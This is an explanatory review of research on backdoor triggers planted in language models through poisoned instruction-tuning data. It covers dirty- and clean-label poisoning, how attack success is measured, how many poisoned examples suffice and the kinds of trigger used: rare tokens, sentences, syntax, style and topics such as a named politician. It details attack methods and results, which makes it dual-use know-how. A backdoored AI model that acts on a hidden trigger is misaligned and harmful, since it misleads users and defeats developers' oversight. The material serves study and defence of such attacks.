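# Backdoor triggers planted in language models through poisoned instruction-tuning examples

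## Instruction tuning, poisoned examples and backdoors

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, writing style, topic or instruction. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Someone can plant backdoors in language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at several stages of development. One is instruction tuning, when developers train a model on written examples to teach it to do what users ask. Someone who adds a small number of crafted examples at this stage can make the finished model misjudge a text, refuse a reasonable request, produce gibberish or help with something harmful whenever the trigger appears.

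Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it a general command of language but doesn't teach it to follow instructions consistently. Instruction tuning then trains the model on pairs of instructions and the responses the developer wants. For example, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained models to judge reviews. In a pair of the kind they used, the input might be a short film review, such as "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat", followed by the question "Is this review positive or negative?", and the response would be "negative". The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "negative" a more probable continuation of that input. Training on thousands of such pairs, covering many kinds of task, produces a model that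 also handles instructions it wasn't trained on.

To turn this pair into a poisoned example, an attacker adds a short, neutral phrase to the end of the review and changes the response to "positive". The training algorithm treats the altered pair like any other. A single such pair would probably do little, but when a number of them share the same phrase, the model learns to rely on that phrase, which predicts "positive" more reliably than the wording of the reviews does. Anyone, not only the attacker, can then make the model label a negative review "positive" by adding the phrase. The model still judges other reviews by their content. Raghuram and colleagues note that an attacker who wants innocent users to trigger the backdoor by accident would choose a short trigger made of common words.

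The altered pair is a dirty-label example, because its response is deliberately wrong. In a clean-label attack, every response stays correct. The attacker takes a favourable review, adds the trigger phrase and leaves the label as "positive". Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, give two reasons why an attacker might prefer this. Annotators who read the data see no wrong labels, and the poison still works if the victim discards the supplied labels and writes new ones. However, the signal is weaker, because a favourable review already gives the model good reason to answer "positive" and the phrase adds less.

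### What the attacker can do

Most research on poisoned instruction data assumes an attacker with little power. In Wan and colleagues' version, the attacker can add roughly 50 to 500 examples to a much larger pool of clean ones but has no access to the victim's weights during training. The victim chooses how long to train, the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the other training data. The attacker can still train a separate model privately and use it to help select the poisoned examples, as Wan and colleagues did.

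*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes four kinds of access an attacker may have: tampering with the training data, reading and editing the weights, publishing a poisoned adapter (a small add-on set of weights that other people merge into their own models), or only uploading data through a provider's fine-tuning service. It finds that tampering with the data is the most common assumption in the literature. Its summary of Wan and colleagues is unreliable. It says their attack depends on gradients, the signals that guide training, and on wrong labels, but the original paper presents a gradient-free method and tests both correct and wrong labels.

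An attacker who can only tamper with the data may be able to change only part of it. Raghuram and colleagues explain how these limits depend on the way a developer organises crowd work. If the company supplies texts and answers and workers write the instructions, a malicious worker can mount only a clean-label attack. Workers who write only the responses are limited to dirty-label poisoning.

Other experiments give the attacker control of the whole training run. In *BadNets*, a study of image classifiers, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) let the attacker change the training settings and even set the weights by hand. In some cases, training did not converge until they changed the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update), which a crowd worker could not have done. Such settings can strongly affect how often a backdoor works. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks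 on Pre-trained Models* by Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), the backdoor worked on every triggered input when the victim fine-tuned at one learning rate and on 65% when the victim used a higher one.

The distinction between an attacker who only contributes data and one who controls the training complicates comparisons between papers. In a laboratory the same people write the poison and run the training, so the distinction depends on the limits they set for themselves. If they tune the training to suit the backdoor, the success rate is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of what an outside contributor would achieve with the same number of examples. The distinction also matters for defences, since screening the submitted data may stop a contributor but not a malicious trainer, who does the screening.

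### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 52,000 instruction–response pairs, 520 of which an attacker wrote. The poisoning rate is 520 divided by 52,000, or 1%. After training, a researcher inserts the trigger into 200 test inputs and counts how often the planted behaviour appears. If it appears 90 times, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90 divided by 200, or 45%. The planted behaviour must be wrong for every test input. For example, a backdoor that forces the answer "positive" should be tested on negative reviews, because a positive review would get that answer anyway.

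The third measure, clean accuracy, is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. It indicates whether the attack would go unnoticed. One of the poisoned models that Raghuram and colleagues trained classified 90.61% of a standard set of film reviews correctly, against 90.66% for a model that had the same training without poison, a difference too small for any developer to notice.

Researchers do not always calculate poisoning rates from the same total. Raghuram and colleagues report a rate of 5% for their main clean-label experiments, but this is a share of the positive reviews only. Their 181 poisoned examples make up 2.6% of the full training set of 6,920. Absolute counts can make the poisoned share seem smaller than it is. A hundred poisoned examples is around 2% of the smaller of the two training sets that Wan and colleagues used, which had about 5,000 examples drawn from ten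 datasets.

An ASR also means little without knowing how often an unpoisoned model gives the same answer. Even an unpoisoned model makes mistakes, and adding a phrase to a review may itself shift the answer a little. If an unpoisoned model called 30 of the 200 triggered reviews positive, the backdoor in the example above would account for about 30 of the 45 percentage points, and the rest would be background error. The proper comparison is a model with the same training minus the poison, tested on the same triggered inputs. Raghuram and colleagues made this comparison for a dirty-label attack with 20 poisoned examples. The poisoned model called every triggered negative film review positive, compared with 16.45% for the unpoisoned model.

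With a gap that wide, the baseline hardly affects the conclusion, but in weaker attacks it decides it. Raghuram and colleagues put the trigger at a random place in each text, then tested the model on restaurant reviews, which had not featured in its training. The ASR was only 13.06%, but the unpoisoned model's was 2.70%, so some of the backdoor had carried over. Without that baseline, the result might have passed for noise. When Kurita and colleagues attacked a spam filter, one of their methods let through 0.4% of triggered spam, the same as the clean filter, and so had achieved nothing. A cruder method let through 97.1%, but the filter's score on ordinary mail (an average over both classes that counts misses as well as false alarms) fell from 99.0 to 41.0. A filter that has largely stopped recognising spam will let through triggered spam too, and any user would discard it after one test.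 An ASR therefore needs both the unpoisoned baseline and the clean accuracy before it can support a claim about a backdoor.

The baseline is harder to define when the output is free text. If a researcher swaps a trigger name into a document and asks for a summary, the reference summary may contain the wrong name, so even an unpoisoned model scores lower. Wan and colleagues therefore compared the drop in the poisoned model's score with the drop in an unpoisoned model's score.

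### Backdoors before instruction tuning

Backdoors in neural networks first drew wide attention in image recognition. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it scores well on a private test set. Their malicious trainer added copies of some training images, each with a small mark and a false label. On handwritten digits, with a bright mark in one corner as the trigger, the network misread more than 99% of marked images in the intended way. Its average error on unmarked images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the poisoned images. On American road signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the unpoisoned network's.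 It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck to it. The backdoor still had some effect after a simulated user retrained the network on clean Swedish signs, when it correctly classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of those with the trigger.

Attacks on text models poisoned either the weights or the training data. Kurita and colleagues poisoned the weights of BERT, a pretrained model that many people downloaded and adapted. Their attacker publishes the altered weights but cannot control the later fine-tuning, which may push the weights in the opposite direction and erase the backdoor. They therefore added a penalty for such conflicts to the attacker's training, and gave the trigger words internal representations similar to those of words like "great". After fine-tuning on film reviews, the triggers turned all negative verdicts positive,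 and clean accuracy was 92.3%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) poisoned the training data instead. They added 50 examples to a sentiment training set of 67,439, a rate of 0.07%, and when those examples openly contained the trigger phrase, the ASR was 100%. To conceal the phrase, they started from a sentence containing it and used a search procedure to replace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, guided by an estimate of how training on the result would change the victim model. They continued until none of the phrase remained, so a defender could not find the poisoned examples by searching for it. Fifty of these concealed examples still produced an ASR of 49% for a film title, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points.

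### What instruction tuning changed

These text attacks each targeted a model that performs one task, so a poisoned sentiment classifier only misjudges sentiment. An instruction-tuned model uses the same weights to classify, translate, summarise and answer questions, so a trigger learned in one task may do harm in another. Wan and colleagues found this when they poisoned some of a model's training tasks and tested it on different ones. They describe such models as a single point of failure, because a fault in one widely used system affects everybody who builds on it. The possible faults are also more varied. Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, present their attack as a generalization of backdoors in classifiers. In their leading example, the trigger is any discussion of a named politician, and the planted behaviour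 is a negative slant in the model's response.

The second change is that developers, who want instruction data in quantity and variety, have gathered much of it from outsiders. Wan and colleagues give several examples. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source datasets. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using prompts that customers had typed into its online interface. The academic project Super-NaturalInstructions invites anyone to submit tasks. The standard attacker, an anonymous contributor, depends on this openness. A developer who wrote and checked every pair in house would shut out that attacker, though not a dishonest employee.

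There is much less evidence that anyone has exploited this vulnerability than that it exists. Wallace and colleagues cite two cases of what they call unsophisticated poisoning of systems in use, Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but they describe no hidden trigger in either, and both cases predate instruction tuning. Raghuram and colleagues remark in a footnote that a backdoor could have caused the inaccurate results in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search engine, but offer no evidence. I have not checked whether there is a confirmed case of a trigger planted through the instruction data of a deployed model, which would take a search of incident reports and news coverage. Laboratory results cannot settle the question, and neither can an absence of complaints, since a successful backdoor has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger.

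## How a small number of poisoned examples teaches a trigger

For each training pair, poisoned or clean, the algorithm computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. It then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole set. If N is the number of pairs and n the number of poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is r = n/N, and the average splits into two parts:

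average loss = (1 − r) × average loss on clean pairs + r × average loss on poisoned pairs

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean part of the loss has 99 times the weight of the poisoned part, but the model can still learn the trigger because the two parts hardly compete. In the earlier example of film reviews with false labels, the model can lower the loss on the poisoned pairs by treating the added phrase as a sign of "positive". No clean pair contains the phrase, so this doesn't raise the loss on the clean pairs. Calling every negative review positive would also lower the poisoned loss, but it would raise the loss on all the clean negative reviews. Training therefore favours the narrow change the attacker wants, which leaves clean accuracy almost intact.

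Wan and colleagues work through a simple case, a linear classifier that counts the words and phrases in a review, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to get a score z. The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^−z). If the trigger phrase appears x times in a review whose training label is "positive", the slope of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

−x / (1 + e^z)

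Training moves the trigger's weight against the slope of the loss, so each poisoned review increases that weight. A review without the trigger has x = 0 and leaves the weight unchanged, so adding clean reviews does not cancel the poison, at least in this model. The increase is largest when the classifier confidently predicts that the poisoned review is negative, and it shrinks as the prediction shifts towards positive.

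The same reasoning suggests why the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than the poisoning rate. Training goes through the dataset in batches, and one full pass is called an epoch. With batches of 32, a set of 1,000 pairs gives about 31 weight updates per epoch and a set of 100,000 gives 3,125, but each poisoned pair contributes to only one update per epoch in either set. If the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs stay the same, a hundred poisoned pairs push the trigger's weight about as much in total in the large set as in the small one.

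A language model has no single weight for a trigger, so updates on clean pairs can disturb what it has learned about one. Unlike a linear classifier, it can also learn its own features. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived exact results for a single quadratic neuron trained on simulated data. They found that when the poisoned share is small, feature learning substantially reduces how strong a trigger must be, and they concluded that audits based on linear estimates can understate the danger. A single neuron is far simpler than a language model, but if the result carries over, a language model may learn a trigger more easily than the linear account implies.

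### What clean examples do

Some clean examples make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also had correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. When the training set also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

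Their explanation is that, in the poisoned images alone, the label 7 could be due to either the patch or the digit being between 0 and 4. Training tends to prefer small changes to the weights, which is called regularization, and this may lead the model to learn the wrong cause. The added images show the same digits without the patch or the false label, so only the patch can explain the 7. The effect was larger still in a language model, Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 lists of numbers, each a reply to a user with a particular first name. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists. They contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones for other users, it answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the name. Training longer on the poisoned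 lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them raised the rate to at most 4.0%.

These backdoors are unusual because the poisoned responses do not show the planted behaviour. In an ordinary attack on review classification, the clean reviews already provide a contrast with the poisoned ones. Still, the experiments suggest that training on a batch of suspect data alone is not a reliable way to judge it, since the same batch may do far more harm in a mixed training set.

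Clean examples that contain the trigger weaken the backdoor. Yan and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that slanted a model's answers against a named politician. They kept the poisoned examples at 0.5% of a training set of 52,000 and added unslanted answers to questions about him. Without the additions, 44.5% of the model's answers about him were negative. This fell to 21.5% when the unslanted answers also made up 0.5% of the set, and to 13.0% when they made up 1%. A second backdoor made the model insert a set line into any Python program it wrote, and its success rate fell from 29.3% to 1.2% when clean Python examples rose from none to 1%. An attacker who chooses a popular topic as the trigger therefore has to outweigh the clean examples already in the data, a problem that choosing a rare phrase avoids.

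### Epochs and learning rate

A model learns a trigger gradually, and how well it learns depends on the training settings. Wan and colleagues tracked this in a 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model built on Google's T5. They trained it on the smaller of their two training sets, which included 100 dirty-label examples, and tested it on negative texts containing the trigger, taken from tasks the model had not seen in training. It misclassified 21.4% of these texts as positive after two epochs and 92.8% after ten, with most of the change between the third and sixth epochs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs rose much earlier and was only 4.5 points below its final level after two epochs.

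Wan and colleagues conclude that poisoned examples take longer to learn than clean ones because they are outliers in the training data, and they suggest stopping training early as a partial defence. Cutting the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000001 for the full ten epochs also weakened the backdoor, to 29.9%, but lowered accuracy by 8.0 points. Stopping after two epochs weakened the backdoor more and reduced accuracy less, though a developer who doesn't know about the poison has no reason to accept either loss of accuracy.

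*Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a 2021 study of image classifiers, compared the training loss on clean and poisoned images for nine attacks and found that it fell much faster on the poisoned images in the first few epochs. The poisoned loss fell faster for stronger attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the same pattern in most cases, but in some the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss and the backdoor still worked well in the end.

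The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different things. The image studies tracked the loss on the poisoned training examples, whereas Wan and colleagues tracked misclassification in tasks they had not poisoned, which requires the model to apply the trigger to new material. A model could fit its poisoned examples early and apply the trigger elsewhere only later. That can't explain all of the delay, however, because Wan and colleagues also found that poisoned examples still tended to have a high loss after two epochs. *BackdoorBench* found that models learned poisoned images faster when there were more of them and their triggers were stronger, and a hundred altered texts spread over five datasets is a weak signal by comparison. Either way, a defender can't assume that the examples a model learns first are the poisoned ones.

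The learning rate also changes how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger, with training sets of 1,000 examples. At the highest learning rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%. At a learning rate sixteen times lower, reaching that level took 90. The number of examples that is enough therefore depends on the training settings.

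### Correct labels and false ones

The slope in the linear model also shows how much less effective poisoned examples are when their labels are correct. If the trigger appears once in a plainly negative review with a score of −3 and a false "positive" label, the push on the trigger's weight is 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 0.95. If it appears once in a plainly favourable review with a score of 3 and a correct label, the push is 1/(1 + e^3), or about 0.05, which is about a twentieth as large. The real gap is narrower, partly because Wan and colleagues picked correctly labelled reviews that were only marginally positive.

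With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of triggered inputs when the examples had false labels and 55.6% when they had correct labels. The correct-label, or clean-label, attack reached 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400, still below the false-label result with 100. Wan and colleagues found that a clean-label attack needed at least 100 examples to be effective. They also report some variation between training runs, so small differences between these figures are unreliable.

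A poisoning attack can succeed often even when every label is correct. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) kept the labels correct and altered the task instruction instead of the text to be classified. Their best method averaged an attack success rate of 95% over four datasets. With correct labels and triggers placed in the text itself, the best average was 46%, so the position of the trigger can matter as much as whether the labels are correct.

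### Count or share

Wan and colleagues' hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of their training set. If the attack's success depends on that share, an attacker would need 10,000 poisoned examples to get the same effect in a set of 500,000, but if it depends on the count, a hundred would still be enough. Their results cannot settle this, because they varied the number of poisoned examples in this attack but not the size of the training set.

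Souly and colleagues varied both the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each training set contained harmless instruction pairs, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned pairs, which were harmful requests containing the trigger with responses that complied. They trained for one epoch, repeated each setting five times and compared the median results. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned pairs. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

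The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, both for harmful requests and for the switch to German. In the German experiment, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The budget allowed only one or two runs per setting at the largest size, so the exact threshold there is uncertain, but a hundredfold difference in share is too large for random variation to explain.

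Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula to summarise the Llama results. With n poisoned examples in a set of N, they obtained

ASR = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^n)

As the number of poisoned examples n grows, the inner power, 0.86^n, shrinks quickly, and so does the influence of the dataset size N. With 10 poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of about 19% in a set of 1,000 and 7% in a set of 100,000. With 30, it gives 80% and 76%. Clean data offers some protection against a very small attack and almost none against a slightly larger one. The formula only describes these runs. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations allowed in the search, can produce a different equation. Their printed equation for GPT-3.5-turbo gives an ASR of 80% at about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, but the experiments needed 50 or more. Rounding in the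 printed constants may explain the difference.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SilentCall* with a different planted behaviour. They trained a 4-billion-parameter tool-using model to issue an extra, unwanted command when the trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the share of examples that were poisoned.

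The poisoned share of the training data did affect how well backdoors stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. This fits the earlier account of contrast, in which clean examples teach the model when not to misbehave. The amount of clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, though, so they provide less evidence about very large training sets than Souly and colleagues' experiments do.

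The evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies. A few dozen were enough for a switch to German, while the unwanted command took nearly a thousand. Yan and colleagues found similar variation within a single training set of 52,000 examples. Only 26 poisoned examples raised the rate of negative answers about the politician from 0% to 26%, but the inserted line of Python began to appear only at about 260 examples, or 0.5%. They suggest that the line was harder to learn because it could appear anywhere in the program.

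The amount of clean data can matter when the poisoned examples come last in training. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning, 20 were too few, but 100 or more worked well. The more harmless data the model had already trained on, the more poisoned examples it took to plant the backdoor. They had no good explanation for this. The clean data they varied was mostly harmless instruction pairs that neither contained the trigger nor related to the planted behaviour. A hundred thousand such pairs may weaken a backdoor less than a few hundred that show the trigger with a normal response.

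### Model size

Larger models learn more from each example, which suggests they should also be easier to poison. Three groups tested this in instruction-tuned models and got mixed results.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Model sizes (parameters) | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | "Positive" for any triggered text | 770 million to 11 billion | More vulnerable up to 3 billion, then level |
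| Wan and colleagues | Unusable output in any task | 770 million to 11 billion | Less vulnerable at 11 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | A fixed label after an altered instruction | 80 million to 11 billion | Usually more vulnerable at the two largest sizes |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative slant on a topic, all weights trained | 7 and 13 billion | Little change |
| Yan and colleagues | Inserted line of code, all weights trained | 7 and 13 billion | Less vulnerable |
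| Yan and colleagues | Negative slant on a topic, adapters only | 7 to 65 billion | Mostly more vulnerable |

In Wan and colleagues' experiments on one family of models, larger models were more vulnerable to one attack and less vulnerable to another. With 100 poisoned examples and "positive" as the target, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as the 770-million-parameter one. When the models were trained to produce unusable output, the trigger lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points on average and the largest's by 25.0. Wan and colleagues attribute the first result to larger models more quickly overwriting what they know. Yan and colleagues suggest, about their own code experiment, that an inserted line unrelated to the request acts as noise, which larger models may be better at ignoring. That explanation would also fit Wan and colleagues'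 second result. Neither group tested its explanation separately, and the two together can account for almost any outcome.

Some of the apparent effects of size may have other causes. An attack that already succeeds nearly every time at 3 billion parameters has little room to improve at 11 billion. Yan and colleagues trained their 7-billion model for three epochs and their 13-billion model for five at half the learning rate, so differences between the two may reflect these settings, which can change a backdoor's success considerably, as well as size. Their runs with adapters covered a wider range of sizes and gave a clearer trend. Between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, negative answers about the politician rose from 33.0% to 40.5% and negative answers about abortion rose from 16.0% to 28.0%, while the unpoisoned models changed little.

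A model's earlier training can matter more than these differences in size. Xu and colleagues poisoned two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2: the base model, and the chat model, which Meta had trained further on human judgements of its responses. The ASR on film reviews was 96.5% for the base model and 76.3% for the chat model. On hate-speech detection it was 83.3% for the base model and 45.6% for the chat model. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how easy a model is to poison.

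## Kinds of trigger: rare tokens, phrases, syntax, style and combinations

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the trigger. A trigger that differs sharply from ordinary text gives the model a clear signal, but it is also easier for a developer to find. The trigger also has to be uncommon, so that everyday use doesn't activate the backdoor. For this reason, *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a study of backdoors that fire when a certain word appears in the chatbot's own answers, requires a word that rarely occurs in ordinary conversation.

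### Inserted tokens and sentences

The crudest trigger is a short string of letters that almost never occurs in normal writing. Researchers often call this design BadNet, after Gu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers. The attacker inserts the string into the text, and the model only has to detect one token. The string means nothing in its sentence, so a reader may well notice it, and software can search for it. ONION, a filter that several research groups have tested, removes each word in turn and treats the word as suspect if the text's perplexity drops sharply. Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text a low probability.

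A fixed sentence is less conspicuous than a rare token. AddSent inserts the same short, grammatical sentence into every poisoned text, such as a remark about having watched a film. The model must detect a particular sequence of familiar words. The sentence would probably pass unnoticed in a film review, but it would look out of place in a question about geography. Counting phrases will also expose it, because the same sentence appears in dozens of texts.

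A model can learn a common word as a trigger. Raghuram and colleagues tested three single-word triggers on the smallest version of FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google, using correctly labelled film reviews. With one common adverb as the trigger, the model called 93.9% of negative reviews positive. The rate was 71.4% with another common adverb and 84.8% with the name of a musical instrument, which looked absurd in a film review. An unpoisoned model's rate was below 9% with each of the three words. The more effective adverb was still easy to find, because it was more strongly associated with positive reviews than any other word they counted.

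### Wording, structure and style

To avoid relying on one conspicuous word, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, spread the signal over many ordinary ones. In any dataset, some words happen to occur more often with one label than with another, and a model learns these associations. The BITE attacker strengthens them by swapping or adding words in examples that already have the target label, so every label stays correct. A language model suggests words that suit the sentence. Gupta and colleagues measure the strength of an association with a z-score. If a share p₀ of all training examples have the target label, and a word occurs in f examples, of which a share p have that label, then

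z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive, and the word "really" occurs in 100 reviews, 50 of them positive. Its z-score is 0. If the attacker adds the word to 50 more positive reviews, it occurs in 150, of which two thirds are positive, and its score rises to about 4.1. No single word determines the label, so the model must learn to combine many such weak correlations. To activate the backdoor, the attacker rewrites the input to include as many of these words as will fit. Each sentence looks natural, but the poisoning leaves suspicious word counts across the dataset, and Gupta and colleagues propose a defence that removes the words with such counts.

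Hidden Killer, an attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, uses a sentence structure as its trigger, whatever the words are. A paraphrasing program rewrites each poisoned text in a pattern that is rare in the dataset, such as a subordinate clause, a comma and then the main clause. "The plot drags" might become "When you watch it, the plot drags". A filter that looks for odd words finds little to remove, but Gupta and colleagues argue that forcing every text into a rare structure produces unnatural sentences, which a developer could easily notice.

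Qi and colleagues also tried using writing style as the trigger. A program rewrites each text in the style of the Bible, and the model must recognise that style even though no particular word or structure defines it. Gupta and colleagues consider the resulting sentences natural but the attack too weak. One such sentence may read well enough, but several among tweets or film reviews would probably seem strange to a reader.

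A trigger can also be a person, company or topic that users naturally mention. In Yan and colleagues' attack, for example, the model answers questions about a politician as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction. The model must recognize a name or, for a topic, the same subject in many different wordings. The trigger looks normal in a user's message, and a single poisoned example may look like an ordinary opinion. A defender who gathered all the examples about one subject might notice that they lean the same way.

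### Five designs under one protocol

Xu and colleagues compared five of these designs on FLAN-T5, using the same training settings and correct labels throughout. They poisoned four datasets: film reviews, forum posts that may contain hate speech, tweets sorted by emotion, and questions sorted by type. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotion | Question type | Average |
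|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 5.1 | 35.9 | 9.0 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Inserted sentence | 13.7 | 52.6 | 15.7 | 2.7 | 21.2 |
| Biblical style | 12.3 | 42.6 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 17.3 |
| Rare sentence structure | 29.7 | 64.8 | 30.2 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
| Label-correlated words (BITE) | 53.8 | 71.0 | 45.5 | 13.6 | 46.0 |

None of the attacks lowered clean accuracy by more than about a third of a percentage point. The sentence-structure trigger and BITE have almost the same average, but BITE was ahead on three datasets and far behind on the fourth. The questions in that dataset average only about ten words, roughly half the length of the other texts, which leaves less room for extra words. Xu and colleagues also point out that BITE has an advantage over the other designs because it uses the labels.

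The table has no figures for an unpoisoned model. On hate speech, the rare token reached 35.9%, and two weak triggers that Xu and colleagues placed in the task instruction reached 35.4% and 35.0%. These similar results from different triggers suggest that an unpoisoned model would already pass about a third of the hateful posts as harmless. If so, the rare token added almost nothing on hate speech, and its average of 17% overstates its effect.

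The ranking also applies only when the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data of four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced the correct responses with the attacker's. On news classification, a rare token succeeded on 59% to 98% of triggered articles, depending on the model, and a rare sentence structure on more than 99%. When the planted behaviour was a set sentence in place of a normal reply, the rare token succeeded at most 1% of the time and the sentence structure at least 96%. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with their training settings, a single rare token does not reliably control a model's output for a whole sentence. They also tested a topic as the trigger, but they put a fixed phrase naming the topic at the start of each instruction, so the result is weak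 evidence about topics that come up naturally.

### Moved, shortened and reworded triggers

A trigger may not appear at test time exactly as it did in training. Raghuram and colleagues tested the effect of position by adding a three-word phrase to correctly labelled film reviews. When the phrase came at the end of the reviews in both training and testing, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.2%. The ASR fell to 67.9% when they moved the phrase to the start of the test reviews, and to 35.2% when they put it at a random place. The unpoisoned model's ASR was about 10%. A model trained with the phrase after the tenth word was much less sensitive to position, with an ASR between 83.0% and 96.6% wherever the phrase appeared in testing.

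Inserting the phrase at random places during both training and testing gave an ASR of only 63.8%. Raghuram and colleagues suspected that the phrase made no sense when it interrupted a sentence, so they moved it to the nearest sentence boundary, and the ASR rose to 97.4%. Placing the phrase between sentences therefore made it less conspicuous and more effective, at least on the kind of review that the attacker had poisoned.

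Shortening the trigger lowered the ASR more. With only the last word of the phrase, the ASR fell from 99.2% to 20.9%. Removing one word had less effect on a longer phrase, which asked for an honest opinion. On full-length film reviews, dropping the last of its four words reduced the ASR from 100% to 46.5%, and on short ones to 90.7%. The shortened trigger may work better on short reviews because they give the model less evidence to weigh against it. Raghuram and colleagues contrast these results with those for image classifiers, where part of a trigger is often quite effective.

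Synonyms worked better than fragments. Replacing "honest" with "truthful" in the same phrase gave an ASR of 99.7% on short reviews and 96.4% on full-length ones, while "candid" gave 95.6% and 74.1%. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model represents these words similarly, so one can substitute for another. Blocking only the exact trigger phrase would not disable such a backdoor.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with a two-word name, using false labels. In Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the full name had an ASR of 86.8%, the first name alone 42.7% and the surname alone 40.8%. A name that had not been a trigger in training scored about 20%, so part of the trigger roughly doubled the background rate, as it did for Raghuram and colleagues' three-word phrase. Reversing the two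 words also weakened the backdoor. Putting one extra word between them reduced the ASR to 74.3%, and three extra words reduced it to 45.1%, about the same as the first name alone. The model had evidently learned something about the order and closeness of the words as well as the words themselves.

### Several triggers in one model

An attacker can also plant more than one trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted three names in the same model, two of people and one of a place. The training data consisted of ten tasks with about 500 examples each, and each name appeared in 150 falsely labelled examples, a poisoning rate of 3% per trigger and 9% altogether. In three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, each name's ASR was within 1.5 percentage points of its ASR in a model with no other trigger. In Llama 3.2, for example, all the results lay between 88% and 92%. The ASR of a fourth name,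 which had not been planted, stayed at about 20%, which indicates that the models had not simply become less accurate.

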